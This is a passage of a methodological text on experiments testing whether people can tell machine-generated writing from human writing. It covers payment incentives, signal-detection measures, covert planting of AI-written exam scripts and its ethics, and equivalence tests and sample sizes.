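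Suppose many people guess on all 20 texts in a test. If the experimenter drops everyone with fewer than eight right answers for "not paying attention", this removes about 13% of them and raises the average score from 50% to 52.8%, although nobody can tell machine-generated text from human writing. Dropping the highest scorers as suspected cheats would lower the average and could hide people who can tell the difference.

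Exclusion rules should depend on evidence other than the judge's accuracy on the test texts. For example, an experimenter could exclude anyone who copies a text from the page, admits using AI, or fails a separate question about what a text said. The experimenter should publish the rules before collecting any data, then report how many judges each rule removed and the results with and without those judges.

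Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial in which they plan to vary the pay, the technical barriers to AI use and the penalties for it. They plan to recruit about 3,000 people from Prolific, with comparison samples from other platforms. They will combine keystrokes, mouse movements, copying and pasting, tab switches, time on each page, automatic text detection and self-reports into measures of AI use that they specified in advance. A detection study could use similar measures, giving more weight to copying and less to the style of written answers.

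## Paying judges and setting the cost of errors

Paying judges for right answers can change a test's results in three ways. Judges may read more carefully, which can raise d'. They may move their cut-off, which changes accuracy and c but not d'. Or they may look for an easier way to earn the money, such as asking a chatbot or rushing through as many texts as possible. Accuracy alone can't show which of these happened.

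When Köbis and Mossink reviewed the literature for their 2020 paper, they found no version of the Turing test that had paid judges for accuracy. Judges in those tests might therefore have failed because they lacked motivation rather than ability. Köbis and Mossink paid for right answers in their own poetry experiments, but they had no unpaid group, so their results don't show whether the money helped.

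### The dating-profile bonus

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman compared judges who were offered a bonus for accuracy with judges who were not. They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific to judge 12 dating profiles each. A version of GPT-3 had written half of the profiles. Everyone received $1.40, and half of the participants could earn another $3 by judging at least nine profiles correctly.

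Participants who could earn the bonus were right 51.6% of the time, no better than the others. According to the paper's supplement, the bonus multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.10), so it probably added no more than about 2.5 percentage points to accuracy. People who spent longer on a profile were no more accurate.

One explanation is that the bonus, though twice the basic pay, gave people little reason to slow down. Someone who guessed had a 7% chance of getting nine or more right, and someone with a true accuracy of 60% had a 23% chance. Improving from guessing to 60% would therefore have earned someone about 46 cents more on average. Doubling the typical 14 seconds per profile would have taken almost three more minutes, time worth about 60 cents at the study's hourly rate.

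The other explanation is that people looked for the wrong things. For example, they took contractions such as "I'm" as a sign of a human writer, although contractions were more common in the machine-generated profiles. A judge who looks harder for contractions will make the same mistake more consistently.

Careful reading narrows both curves by reducing the random variation in a judge's impressions, but it doesn't change which features the judge considers machine-like. Suppose both curves become a third narrower. A judge with a d' of 1 improves to 1.5, and accuracy on an even test rises from 69% to 77%. A judge with a d' of 0 stays at 0. A judge who misreads the cues and has a d' of −0.4 falls to −0.6, and accuracy drops from 42% to 38%.

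Pay could still help capable judges who would otherwise skim, but no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned bonuses among people already good at recognizing machine text. Feedback is more promising than pay for judges with wrong ideas about machine writing.

### Bonuses in other tasks

Evidence from related tasks suggests that bonuses usually have little effect. Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, found that financial incentives did not improve people's detection of deepfake videos. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters of AI output were right 67.3% of the time without a bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus seemed to help on harder items, but that result was barely significant and was one of several comparisons.

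For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran one pilot study without a bonus and another that paid 10 cents for each correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on the math questions was about three percentage points higher with the bonus. The two pilots used different people, recruited at different times, so the bonus may not have caused the whole difference.

A bonus may work better if it directs effort where it is useful. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people made decisions with AI advice. On the cases where people were better than the AI, they were right 49.9% of the time with no bonus, 48.2% with the same bonus for every case, and 57.3% with a bonus aimed at cases where human effort mattered most. An experimenter could pay a higher bonus for difficult texts, but it would need to apply equally often to human and machine texts. Otherwise, judges could use the size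 of the bonus to guess who wrote the text.

Some judges may not care about small payments. Alston, Deryugina and Shurchkov (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Table*, offered 1,116 academics and doctoral students a choice of rewards for completing a survey. Only 25% took a $5 gift card, while 57% preferred a one-in-twenty chance of a $100 card and 18% refused payment. Almost half of those aged 60 or older refused, compared with about 1% of those under 30. If a study of professors offers everyone the same $5 bonus, differences between age groups could partly reflect how much they want the money. Letting judges decline payment would identify some of those it doesn't motivate.

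### Costs that move the cut-off

An experimenter can use points or money to imitate the costs of mistakes at work. Suppose that a judge has a d' of 1 and that half the texts are machine-written. Every right answer earns one point, a miss costs one point, and a false accusation costs three. The best-cut-off formula then gives

β = (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 2

c = ln(2)/1 ≈ 0.69

The machine curve's mean is 0.5 above the midpoint and the human curve's is 0.5 below it. A cautious judge whose cutoff is 0.69 above the midpoint therefore has a hit rate of Φ(0.5 − 0.69), or 42%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−0.5 − 0.69), or 12%. This judge classifies 65% of texts correctly, compared with 69% for an unbiased judge of the same ability. But the cautious judge earns an average of 19 points per 100 texts, while the unbiased judge earns only 7.

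Larger penalties can make the same judge look almost helpless.

| Cost of a false accusation | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 3 points | 0.69 | 42% | 12% | 65% |
| 9 points | 1.61 | 13% | 2% | 56% |

Real judges would probably move their cut-offs less than this.

A bonus for accuracy can also make judges look better without improving their ability. Suppose a judge with a d' of 1 dislikes accusing people and starts with a c of 1. On a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, this judge is right 62% of the time. If a bonus for each right answer leads the judge to lower c to 0, accuracy rises to 69% although d' hasn't changed.

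Some penalties leave the best cut-off for calling a text machine-generated unchanged. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a study that paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. If those amounts apply equally to misses and false alarms, the best cut-off is the same as with no penalty. Judges need some starting credit when there are penalties, because an experimenter can't realistically collect money from them.

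Experimenters should tell judges the penalty for each kind of error. Otherwise, one teacher may worry more about accusing an honest student and another about rewarding a cheat, and their cut-offs will differ for reasons the experimenter can't see. Experimenters who want to measure ability should make the two penalties equal. A second round with unequal penalties can show how far judges move their cut-offs, although losing a few points is a poor substitute for the consequences of a real accusation.

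### Comparing payment schemes

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI help. Basic pay appeared in 83 of the papers and bonuses in 52, but researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. Only 12 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. The choice of payment scheme matters because each one rewards a different way of answering.

| Scheme | Effect on risk-taking | Effect on speed |
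|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | No financial reason to take risks or avoid them | Finishing early raises hourly pay |
| Pay per text | The same as flat pay | A strong reason to hurry if judges can choose how many texts to read |
| Bonus per correct answer | Judges do best by giving the likelier answer every time | Slowing down pays only if the extra accuracy is worth more than the time |
| Prize for the best judge | Unusual guesses and extreme confidence can pay off | Likely winners have a reason to slow down, but others may give up |
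| Quadratic scoring rule | Honest probabilities pay best on average | The reward for careful reading can be small |

Paying per text is the riskiest of these methods for data quality. At 5 cents a text, a judge who reads each one for a minute earns $3 an hour, while one who clicks at random every five seconds earns $36. Giving everyone the same number of texts limits how much they can gain by rushing, but judges can still raise their hourly pay by finishing sooner. A bonus for correct answers doesn't solve the problem if judges can judge as many texts as they like, because random clicking still earns the bonus half the time.

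A less obvious flaw of a prize for the best judge is that it rewards judges for differing from the others when they are unsure. Suppose 100 judges would all give the same answers and draw lots for the prize, so that each has a 1% chance of winning. If one of them changes an answer on a doubtful text to one with a 45% chance of being right, that judge becomes slightly less accurate on average but wins outright if the new answer is right. The judge's chance of winning therefore rises from 1% to 45%. Real judges don't agree so perfectly, but they still have this incentive.

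A bonus for passing a threshold, such as the one for nine correct profiles, can also distort effort. People have little reason to try if they think they can't reach the threshold or are sure they will.

Any payment for accuracy makes cheating more attractive. With 60 texts at 10 cents per correct answer, an honest judge who is right 60% of the time earns $3.60. A judge who copies answers from a chatbot that is right 98% of the time earns $5.88, probably in less time. A prize for the best judge would make the difference far larger.

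Chang and colleagues compared their two pilots partly to see whether the bonus had caused a suspiciously large jump in accuracy, a sensible check before a full study. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), adding a monetary incentive to the instructions hardly changed the average accuracy of 23 language models (68.1% without it and 68.6% with it), so accuracy that doesn't change with incentives might also be a sign of cheating with AI. This would be a poor test of individual judges, since the bonus for judging dating profiles didn't change people's accuracy either. The trial registered by Kuruvila and colleagues should give better evidence, because it will compare AI use among people offered no bonus, a low one or a high one.

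### Paying for honest probabilities

A quadratic scoring rule pays judges according to how close their stated probability is to the truth. Suppose a judge says there is a probability r that a machine wrote the text. The payment in dollars is

- 1 − (1 − r)² if a machine wrote it
- 1 − r² if a person wrote it

A judge who privately thinks the probability is 70% could state several different figures.

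| Stated probability | Payment if a machine wrote it | Payment if a person wrote it | Average the judge can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 |

Stating the honest figure, 70%, earns the most on average, 0.7 × $0.91 + 0.3 × $0.51, or $0.79. More generally, a judge who believes q but states r earns (r − q)² dollars less on average than by stating q. Exaggerating from 70% to 80% costs only a cent, so judges need to be told plainly that honesty pays best.

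The rule pays little extra for reading the texts. Someone who always answers 50% without reading earns 75 cents per text, while a judge with a d' of 1 who reads every text on an even test and states accurate probabilities earns about 80 cents. The experimenter can strengthen the reward for reading by raising the stakes and lowering the fixed pay to compensate. It also helps to pay for one randomly chosen text instead of all of them. Paying up to $20 for one text in 100 costs the same on average as paying up to 20 cents for each, but judges may take each answer more seriously.

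Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, used a similar rule with 158 students in Japan. The students read news articles and estimated what percentage of each one an AI had written. They gave a first estimate, then a revised one after reading the article again. The payment for an estimate was

max(0, 2300 − 0.3 × error²) yen

Here the error is in percentage points, and the maximum payment is about $15. The researchers drew one first estimate and one revised estimate at random, and weighted them 20% and 80%. They also banned phones and tablets, and made everyone answer a quiz on the instructions correctly before starting.

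On articles that GPT-4o had written or continued, the students' estimates were off by an average of 30 to 33 percentage points. Always answering 50 would have been off by only 27.5 points, and would have guaranteed at least 1,550 yen before deducting the price of any help they bought from a chatbot or another participant. Paying people to state their beliefs honestly therefore doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate. Everyone worked under the same payment rule, so the experiment can't show whether the payment improved their estimates.

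The quadratic rule also relies on judges wanting the highest average payment. A judge who dislikes risk may believe 70% but state 60% to avoid a very low payment. One remedy is to use the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.91 gives a 91% chance. Judges then have the best chance of winning when they state their honest probability, whether or not they like risk.

### Conversation partners and writers

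The human partners in a Turing test have incentives too, and a bored partner may pretend to be a robot. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) report in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that some people playing Human or Not?, an online game with over 1.5 million players, tried to answer as an AI would.

Even a few such partners can distort a test's results. A judge with a d' of 2 normally picks the human in 92% of three-party conversations. If one partner in five imitates a robot, and the judge is right in only 30% of those conversations, overall accuracy falls to 80%. That corresponds to a d' of about 1.2, although neither the judge nor the machine has changed.

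Rahimov and colleagues paid judges and their human partners for the same result. In their "enhanced" test, a judge chatted with a person and a small Llama model for five minutes. The judge and the person each received 50 cents, plus another 50 cents if the judge correctly identified which partner was human. In the "simple" test, judges received a flat 50 cents and chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always the AI.

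| Instructions to the model | Simple test | Enhanced test |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 28 of 41 correct (68%) | 27 of 29 correct (93%) |
| Told to imitate a person | 18 of 41 correct (44%) | 22 of 31 correct (71%) |

These results don't show that the bonus helped, because the enhanced test also had longer conversations, a quiz on the instructions and a human partner for comparison. The two tests' percentages also measure different things. Every partner in the simple test was an AI, so its scores are hit rates, and a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. The enhanced test was a forced choice, in which the judges' d' was about 2.1 for the model with no special instructions and 0.8 for the one told to imitate a person. A fair test of the bonus would use the enhanced format for everyone and randomly vary only the pay.

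Judges can pick the human less than half the time because the human partners are uncooperative or because the judges misread a real difference. The second cause is not a flaw in the experiment, though Rahimov and colleagues argue that such a result must mean something is wrong with it. Paying partners for being recognized as human helps to rule out uncooperativeness. It also makes the test less like ordinary online conversation, where people seldom try to prove they are human, so researchers should report what they told and paid the partners.

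When a test uses written texts, the writers' incentives matter. Tabach warned some writers about AI detection, but they faced no penalty for using the chatbot. He cites research in which plagiarism fell sharply when students faced real penalties. Among medical students, the share of plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive classes after their school introduced detection software along with penalties. At the University of Botswana, where students were only warned about the software, it fell from 20.5% to 16.2%. The two studies differed in other ways too, but they suggest that students at risk of punishment may work harder to avoid detection than volunteers do. If so, generated texts from volunteers could be easier to recognize than those teachers receive.

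Human writers also need a reason to write as they normally would. If they get a bonus whenever judges recognize them as human, they may add spelling mistakes or invent personal stories. Experimenters should instead reward them for doing what the writing is usually meant to do, such as making a clear argument in an essay or giving useful details in a review.

### Organizers who gain from one result

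Organizers may also prefer a particular result. An AI company may want its model to pass as human, while a company that sells detection software may want human readers to fail. Either could make people look worse at spotting machine text by paying a low flat fee that encourages hurrying, or by penalizing false accusations heavily and reporting only accuracy. Organizers can also choose the most convincing machine texts, as Köbis and Mossink did openly to test the effect.

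Repeating a test until it gives the desired result is another danger. If judges are only guessing, each test has a 5% chance of producing a result that seems statistically significant. An organizer who runs five independent tests has a 23% chance of getting at least one such result.

Preregistration makes such choices visible. Before collecting data, organizers publish their plan, including the payment scheme, the instructions to everyone involved, and how they will choose texts, decide when to stop recruiting judges and analyze the answers. Köbis and Mossink preregistered their experiments, as did Fu and Hanaki. Jakesch and colleagues preregistered only their last two experiments, which didn't include the bonus. Preregistration doesn't make a poor design fair or stop someone who knows the answers from giving judges hints.

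An independent party that holds the answers can prevent that. The procedure could work as follows:

1. The organizer submits more machine texts than the test needs, and the independent party draws some of them at random.
2. The independent party adds human texts that it has checked, gives every text a random code and keeps the list of answers.
3. It publishes a hash of the list, which is a short string calculated from the file. Anyone can later use the hash to check that nobody has altered the list.
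4. The staff who deal with judges see only the coded texts.
5. After the last judge has finished and the organizer has applied the exclusion rules, the independent party releases the answers and all the results.

The independent party should receive the same fee whatever the outcome, and its contract should let it publish the results without the organizer's approval. Judges will have to wait until the whole test is over for any accuracy bonus, because the size of an early payment could reveal which answers were right.

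## Testing judges who do not know they are being tested

In nearly all the experiments so far, judges knew that a machine might have written some of the texts. A lecturer marking essays gets no such reminder and may be thinking only about whether the argument holds up. Asking judges "Is this machine-written?" measures how well they can tell once someone has raised the possibility. To learn how often they notice on their own, the experimenter has to plant machine-written texts in the judges' ordinary work.

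### What changes when people know

Judges who are told they are being tested become more suspicious, read more closely and expect many machine texts. Closer reading can raise d', while suspicion and the expectation of many machine texts lower the cut-off.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured how people judge the sender of a message when nobody suggests that AI may have written it. They recruited 671 people in the United States without mentioning AI, and kept 647 of them for the analysis. Each participant imagined getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application, and rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and diligence. ChatGPT had written all the emails, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about them.

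| What the researchers told readers | Average rating of Alex (0 is the overall mean) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email alone | 0.39 |
| It could be Alex's or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who got no information rated Alex as highly as those who believed Alex had written every word. The last row shows that they would have minded a chatbot, so they apparently didn't think of one, although 46% of the participants had used one for their own messages in the previous two weeks. Some may have had doubts but rated Alex charitably, which we can't tell from the ratings. The University of Michigan describes two newer experiments, with over 1,300 people, in which most participants again didn't consider AI unprompted.

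### Blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have a longer record of testing people without their knowledge. In *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories*, Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) describe two studies from the 1970s in which drug-testing laboratories missed more drugs when test samples looked like ordinary work. False positives rose in one study and fell in the other. A 2001 study of blood-lead testing also found more errors in blind tests than in declared ones. Even so, only 10% of American forensic laboratories ran blind tests in 2014, down from more than 20% in 2002.

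The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, started its program in 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain how it works:

1. A quality division, separate from the analysts, studies real cases to learn what evidence and paperwork usually look like.
2. Its staff invent a case. For a drunk-driving test, they make up a driver and fill a standard police kit with purchased blood of known alcohol content, after removing the vendor's labels.
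3. The kit goes to the police property room and gets a barcode there. If a case needs a request for analysis, the division sends one in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this.
4. The laboratory assigns the case to an analyst, usually at random.
5. The division compares the analyst's result with the known answer.

By 2018, the aim was for mock cases to equal 5% of each section's casework. The division submitted 973 samples from September 2015 to the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time and recognized 51 as tests. (In 40 of the 901, examiners knew that they were rechecking a colleague's work without seeing the conclusions. Leaving those out, analysts recognized 5.9%.)

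Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. An examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never handled that gun.

Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 samples satisfactorily, but those answers were not necessarily all correct, because the laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 mock firearms cases completed by June 2021. Examiners made no false matches or false exclusions, but they called 40% of comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of those between items from different guns. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, so the results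 describe the laboratory's procedure more than any one person's skill.

### Obstacles and remedies

In 2018, Mejia and colleagues met staff from seven laboratory systems to discuss what stops laboratories from running blind tests. The table gives the obstacles and remedies they listed, with a possible equivalent for a university that plants essays.

| Obstacle | Remedy in a laboratory | Equivalent for essays |
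|---|---|---|
| Mock evidence looks unrealistic | Train the people who make it and share materials between laboratories | Ask a lecturer who won't take part to check the essays |
| Paperwork looks unrealistic | Learn local habits from the police, including their spelling mistakes | Set up normal student accounts and use normal file formats |
| Blind tests cost extra | Start with a pilot, find a senior backer and buy materials jointly | Budget for the extra grading |
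| An outsider must submit the case and may reveal it | Choose a discreet police partner and limit contact with examiners | Let the exams office submit the essays |
| Staff must track tests without examiners noticing | Use software with a flag that only quality staff can see | Keep the list outside the grading system |
| Someone may treat a mock result as real | Alert a few people who handle reports and keep invented profiles out of national databases | Remove planted essays before calculating class averages |
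| Laboratories have no standard measures | Let each laboratory choose for now and work toward a standard | Define "noticing" before the test |
| Managers believe in perfect accuracy or fear the consequences of errors | Win senior support and treat errors as chances to improve | Don't publish results for individual lecturers |

### Planted exam answers

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues ran such a test at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). They created 33 fake students and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five psychology exams that students took at home. The graders also had 1,134 real scripts, so the fake students' scripts made up about 5% of the total. The prompts asked only for an answer of a certain length with references, and the researchers did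 not change the wording of the answers. Graders were given the university's usual advice on misconduct, which included watching for answers that seemed too good to be true.

The judges flagged four of the 63 scripts (6%) and mentioned AI in two of those cases. All four were sets of short answers, and the judges flagged none of the 17 longer essays. On average, the machine scripts scored about half a grade class higher than the students' own.

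The experiment shows only that the scripts went undetected, though Scarfe and colleagues call them "virtually undetectable". In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (2023), a test from the same year, programming instructors and teaching assistants who knew they were being tested caught 69% of AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of human ones, which gives a d' of about 1.3. Code and psychology essays are too different for a direct comparison, but a very cautious grader with the same d' could still have caught only 6% of the machine scripts at Reading. Such caution would be reasonable, because machine scripts are rare in ordinary grading and an accusation is serious.

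The number of real scripts that graders flagged would help to determine whether they were cautious or unable to tell the difference. With a hit rate of 6%, graders with a d' of 1.3 would flag about three of the 1,134 real scripts, while graders who couldn't tell at all would flag about 72. Scarfe and colleagues don't give the number, but they mention that graders reported misconduct only a "few times", which suggests caution. The 6% is also out of date, because models now write better and graders have had three more years to get used to them.

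Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) ran a later test at ETH Zurich, mainly to study grades. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*, they planted two machine-written scripts in each of two take-home algorithms exams, among 134 and 122 student scripts. They kept the best of three attempts at each problem and removed telltale headings and bullet points. The grader of one of the eight problems expressed suspicion while grading. After the researchers revealed the experiment, the other graders said they couldn't tell the machine solutions from the students', even knowing which they were. These later statements are weaker evidence than a record made during grading, because people may misremember what they suspected.

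### Measuring false alarms and silent suspicion

Neither university could calculate a false-alarm rate, since some of the real students may have used a chatbot. An experimenter can solve this by also planting scripts known to be human, for example by paying former students to answer the same questions under supervision. If graders flag one of these as machine-written, it is certainly a false alarm. Measuring a low rate requires many such scripts, though. If graders wrongly flag three human scripts in 1,000, a test with 63 human scripts will most likely produce no false alarms.

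Formal flags also miss suspicions that graders keep to themselves. A grader may be fairly sure that a chatbot wrote an essay but not flag it because they can't prove it. A school that wants to know how many cheats get caught should count this as a miss, but it reveals little about the grader's ability. After grading ends, and before revealing the test, the experimenter can ask whether any script seemed unusual, then why, and only then whether the grader suspected a chatbot. Starting with the broad question avoids suggesting the idea to the grader.

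The experimenter should also ask graders whether any script seemed to be part of a test. In Houston, recognizing a mock case spoils it. But a grader who recognizes a planted essay as machine-written has done well, while one who notices that the student isn't on the class list has only discovered the test.

The same graders can later take a test they know about, with new texts of the same kind. If they catch 6% of machine essays unprompted and 70% when asked, the school should look at workload, guidance and reporting rules before paying for detection training. If they catch few even when asked, and do no better than chance, reminders to be vigilant will mostly produce false accusations.

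### Deception, consent and harm

Covert tests deceive people at work and give them no chance to refuse. At Reading, the head of the ethics committee classed the study as quality assurance, so it didn't need a research ethics application or consent from graders. Senior staff approved it, and the university paid for extra grading. Afterward, the head of the school chaired two sessions to explain the study, and Scarfe and colleagues describe the graders as very supportive. Ding and colleagues waited until grading was over to ask their graders for permission to use the results, and all agreed. In both cases, staff may have found it awkward to object to a finished project that their own department had run.

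There is a good case for some deception, because asking graders for consent just before the test would reveal that they were being tested. Employers also check the quality of work without asking permission each time. But a published study makes the staff research subjects, even if it is called quality assurance. An ethics committee should review the plan, and the experimenter should make sure that readers can't work out how a particular grader did.

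Students and applicants can be harmed without ever seeing a planted text. Where grades depend on rank, high-scoring machine scripts lower real students' grades. A fake job applicant may take an interview from a real one, and a fake manuscript takes hours of a volunteer reviewer's time. Experimenters should withdraw planted texts before anyone makes a decision based on them, and avoid settings where this is impossible. They also need students' consent to use their work in research. Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*, obtained students' consent for a study that mixed their old answers with ChatGPT's without telling the graders.

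Debriefing can also cause harm. Graders who learn that they missed nearly every machine script may start accusing more students, and most of the extra accusations could be false. The experimenter should show them the false-alarm rate along with the hit rate, and explain that a hunch is no better evidence than it was before the study.

### Agreeing in advance to surprise tests

It is fairer to ask people at the start of the year whether they accept unannounced tests, without saying when the tests will come. Houston's analysts similarly know that the program exists but not which cases are mock. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* reports a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, in which those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favorably than the others did. Experience with blind tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with willing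 staff may have been quicker to adopt the tests.

The weakness of this arrangement is that people may keep watching for tests. Houston gives analysts a gift card for spotting a mock case and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. This helps the quality division make mock cases harder to spot, but Hundl and colleagues say that the reward made analysts unusually alert to the program. A similar reward for essay graders would pay them to look for machine writing, so the test would no longer be covert.

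A university could make graders less alert to generated text by asking them to consent to checks on grading in general, listing generated text alongside plagiarism and inconsistent marks. It should wait some months before planting the first essay and keep planted essays rare. Staff should be able to decline without giving a reason, see their own results afterward and withdraw them from the study. The agreement should rule out using the results in decisions about pay or promotion.

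## How many judges and texts, and what a chance-level result means

Judges can score close to 50% because the texts are indistinguishable or because the judges missed a usable difference. A few judges may also be skilled even though the average is near 50%, or the test may have been too small to show anything.

### What a non-significant difference shows

Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people and concluded that people can't recognize machine text. Participants rated news fragments on a slider from machine to human, and the average ratings of machine and human fragments did not differ significantly (p = 0.38). If there were no true difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 38% of the time, but this doesn't show that the true difference is zero, or even small.

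About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so probably only about 46 of the judgments concerned human writing. An average of 46 ratings is imprecise, however many machine ratings the researchers compare it with. With groups of these sizes, the published test result implies a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.42. (The paper gives 0.04, which fits only if the groups were equally large.) If the difference is in the right direction, the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 58% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. That is close to the 59% that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured, so the two studies may not disagree.

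Loth and colleagues also treat the middle of the slider as the chance level, and note that all six models' average ratings were near it. But if human fragments had averaged 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, a machine average of 0.5 would have shown that readers could tell the two apart.

The finding on expertise is also doubtful. "Expertise" here means how familiar people said they were with fake news, and it correlated with accuracy at 0.35. If nobody could tell the texts apart, accuracy should correlate with other measures only by chance. One explanation is that people who know a lot about fake news may be more suspicious, and the most suspicious people are the most accurate when nearly every text is machine-written.

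The correlations may not come from the full sample either. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) had already reported the same values from 154 people and 918 judgments. The later paper reports a correlation of −0.10 between political extremity and accuracy as non-significant (p = 0.12), which fits a sample of roughly 240 people. With 1,054 people, the same correlation would have been clearly significant.

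### Testing whether accuracy is close to chance

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for proof of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant test. One study in the review by Ramos concluded from a p-value of 0.27 that 45 mental health clinicians could not distinguish generated advice from experts' advice.

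An equivalence test checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin the researcher chose in advance, because no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without testing everyone. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain research, where the margin is 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale, the point at which patients start to feel "slightly better". For a detection test, the margin might be five percentage points on either side of 50%, if a reader who is right 55% of the time would be of no practical use.

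The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one against an accuracy of 45% or lower and one against an accuracy of 55% or higher. If the researcher can reject both possibilities, accuracy is equivalent to chance for practical purposes. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 45% and 55% gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side.

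Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected data that would pass such a test. They took Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-5.4 write a new post of the same length from a summary of each. In one part of their experiment, 81 volunteers made 1,478 judgments of 678 posts without help. The table compares their result with others.

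| Study | Accuracy | 90% interval | Differs from 50%? | Within five points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, posts without help | 50.2% | 48.0–52.4% | Not shown | Yes |
| *Creating a digital poet* | about 51% | about 46–56% | Not shown | Not shown |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | 55.4% | 52.6–58.2% | Yes | Not shown |
| Invented study, 10,000 independent judgments | 52% | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |

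The poetry study is inconclusive, although its average is close to 50%. The invented study shows that people can beat chance by a margin too small to matter.

### How many judgments

For independent judgments and a true accuracy of 50%, the number needed is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

Here 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at 5%. The 1.282 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence if true accuracy is 50%. The 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss, and 0.05 is the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed, to about 3,400. If true accuracy is 52%, a study needs about 1,700 judgments to show that it is below 55%.

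Judgments by the same person are not independent, because someone who judges one text well will probably judge the next one well too. If each judge reads m texts and the correlation between any two of a judge's results is ρ, the researcher has to multiply the number of judgments needed if judgments were independent by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 30 texts per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45 and the total is about 2,100 judgments, or 70 judges.

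A correlation of 0.05 means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If the average is 50%, roughly one judge in six would have a true accuracy above 61%. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), clinicians' judgments of whether an AI had written a case description had a correlation of about 0.08, and at that value the test would need about 95 judges. The comparison is rough, because the 0.08 describes how consistently people answered "AI", and a tendency to favor one answer has little effect on accuracy when half the texts are machine-generated.

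Because accuracy varies between people, a study also needs a minimum number of judges. Ramos includes a study in which seven university instructors scored close to chance on machine-generated student questions. If instructors' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 points, a 90% interval for their average accuracy, based on seven instructors, extends about eight points either way, even if each reads thousands of questions. Such a study can describe the seven instructors without showing that instructors in general are within five points of chance.

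### Allowing for differences between texts

Texts are a sample too. Suppose some are easier than others, and the share of judges who get a text right has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across texts. If all 70 judges read the same 30 texts, the chance of demonstrating equivalence falls from 80% to about 28%. If each judge instead reads 30 texts drawn at random from 300, it falls only to about 75%. Both designs give 2,100 judgments, but 30 texts are too few to represent a whole kind of writing.

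A mixed model can account for both kinds of variation. One version, for judge i and text j, is

z(chance of answering "machine") = a + aᵢ + (d + dᵢ) × M + tⱼ

M is ½ for a machine text and −½ for a human one. The average lean toward "machine" is a, and aᵢ is this judge's difference from it. The average sensitivity (d') is d, and dᵢ is this judge's difference from it. The last term, tⱼ, is how machine-like the text seems compared with others of its kind. The model treats aᵢ, dᵢ and tⱼ as random draws from bell curves and estimates the width of each curve. The margin of error for d then accounts for the fact that another study would have used other people and texts.

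Shu and colleagues used a simpler version, which models whether each answer was right, with one term for the person and one for the text. The model that Marklová and colleagues fitted to their poetry data has a term only for the person, so it leaves out the variation between poems.

Item response theory is closely related. Its two-parameter version extends the Rasch model by giving each text a discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with skill. It needs a lot of data and works poorly if skill hardly affects the answers. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tried it on people telling AI music from human music, found extremely low discriminations, and switched to mixed models.

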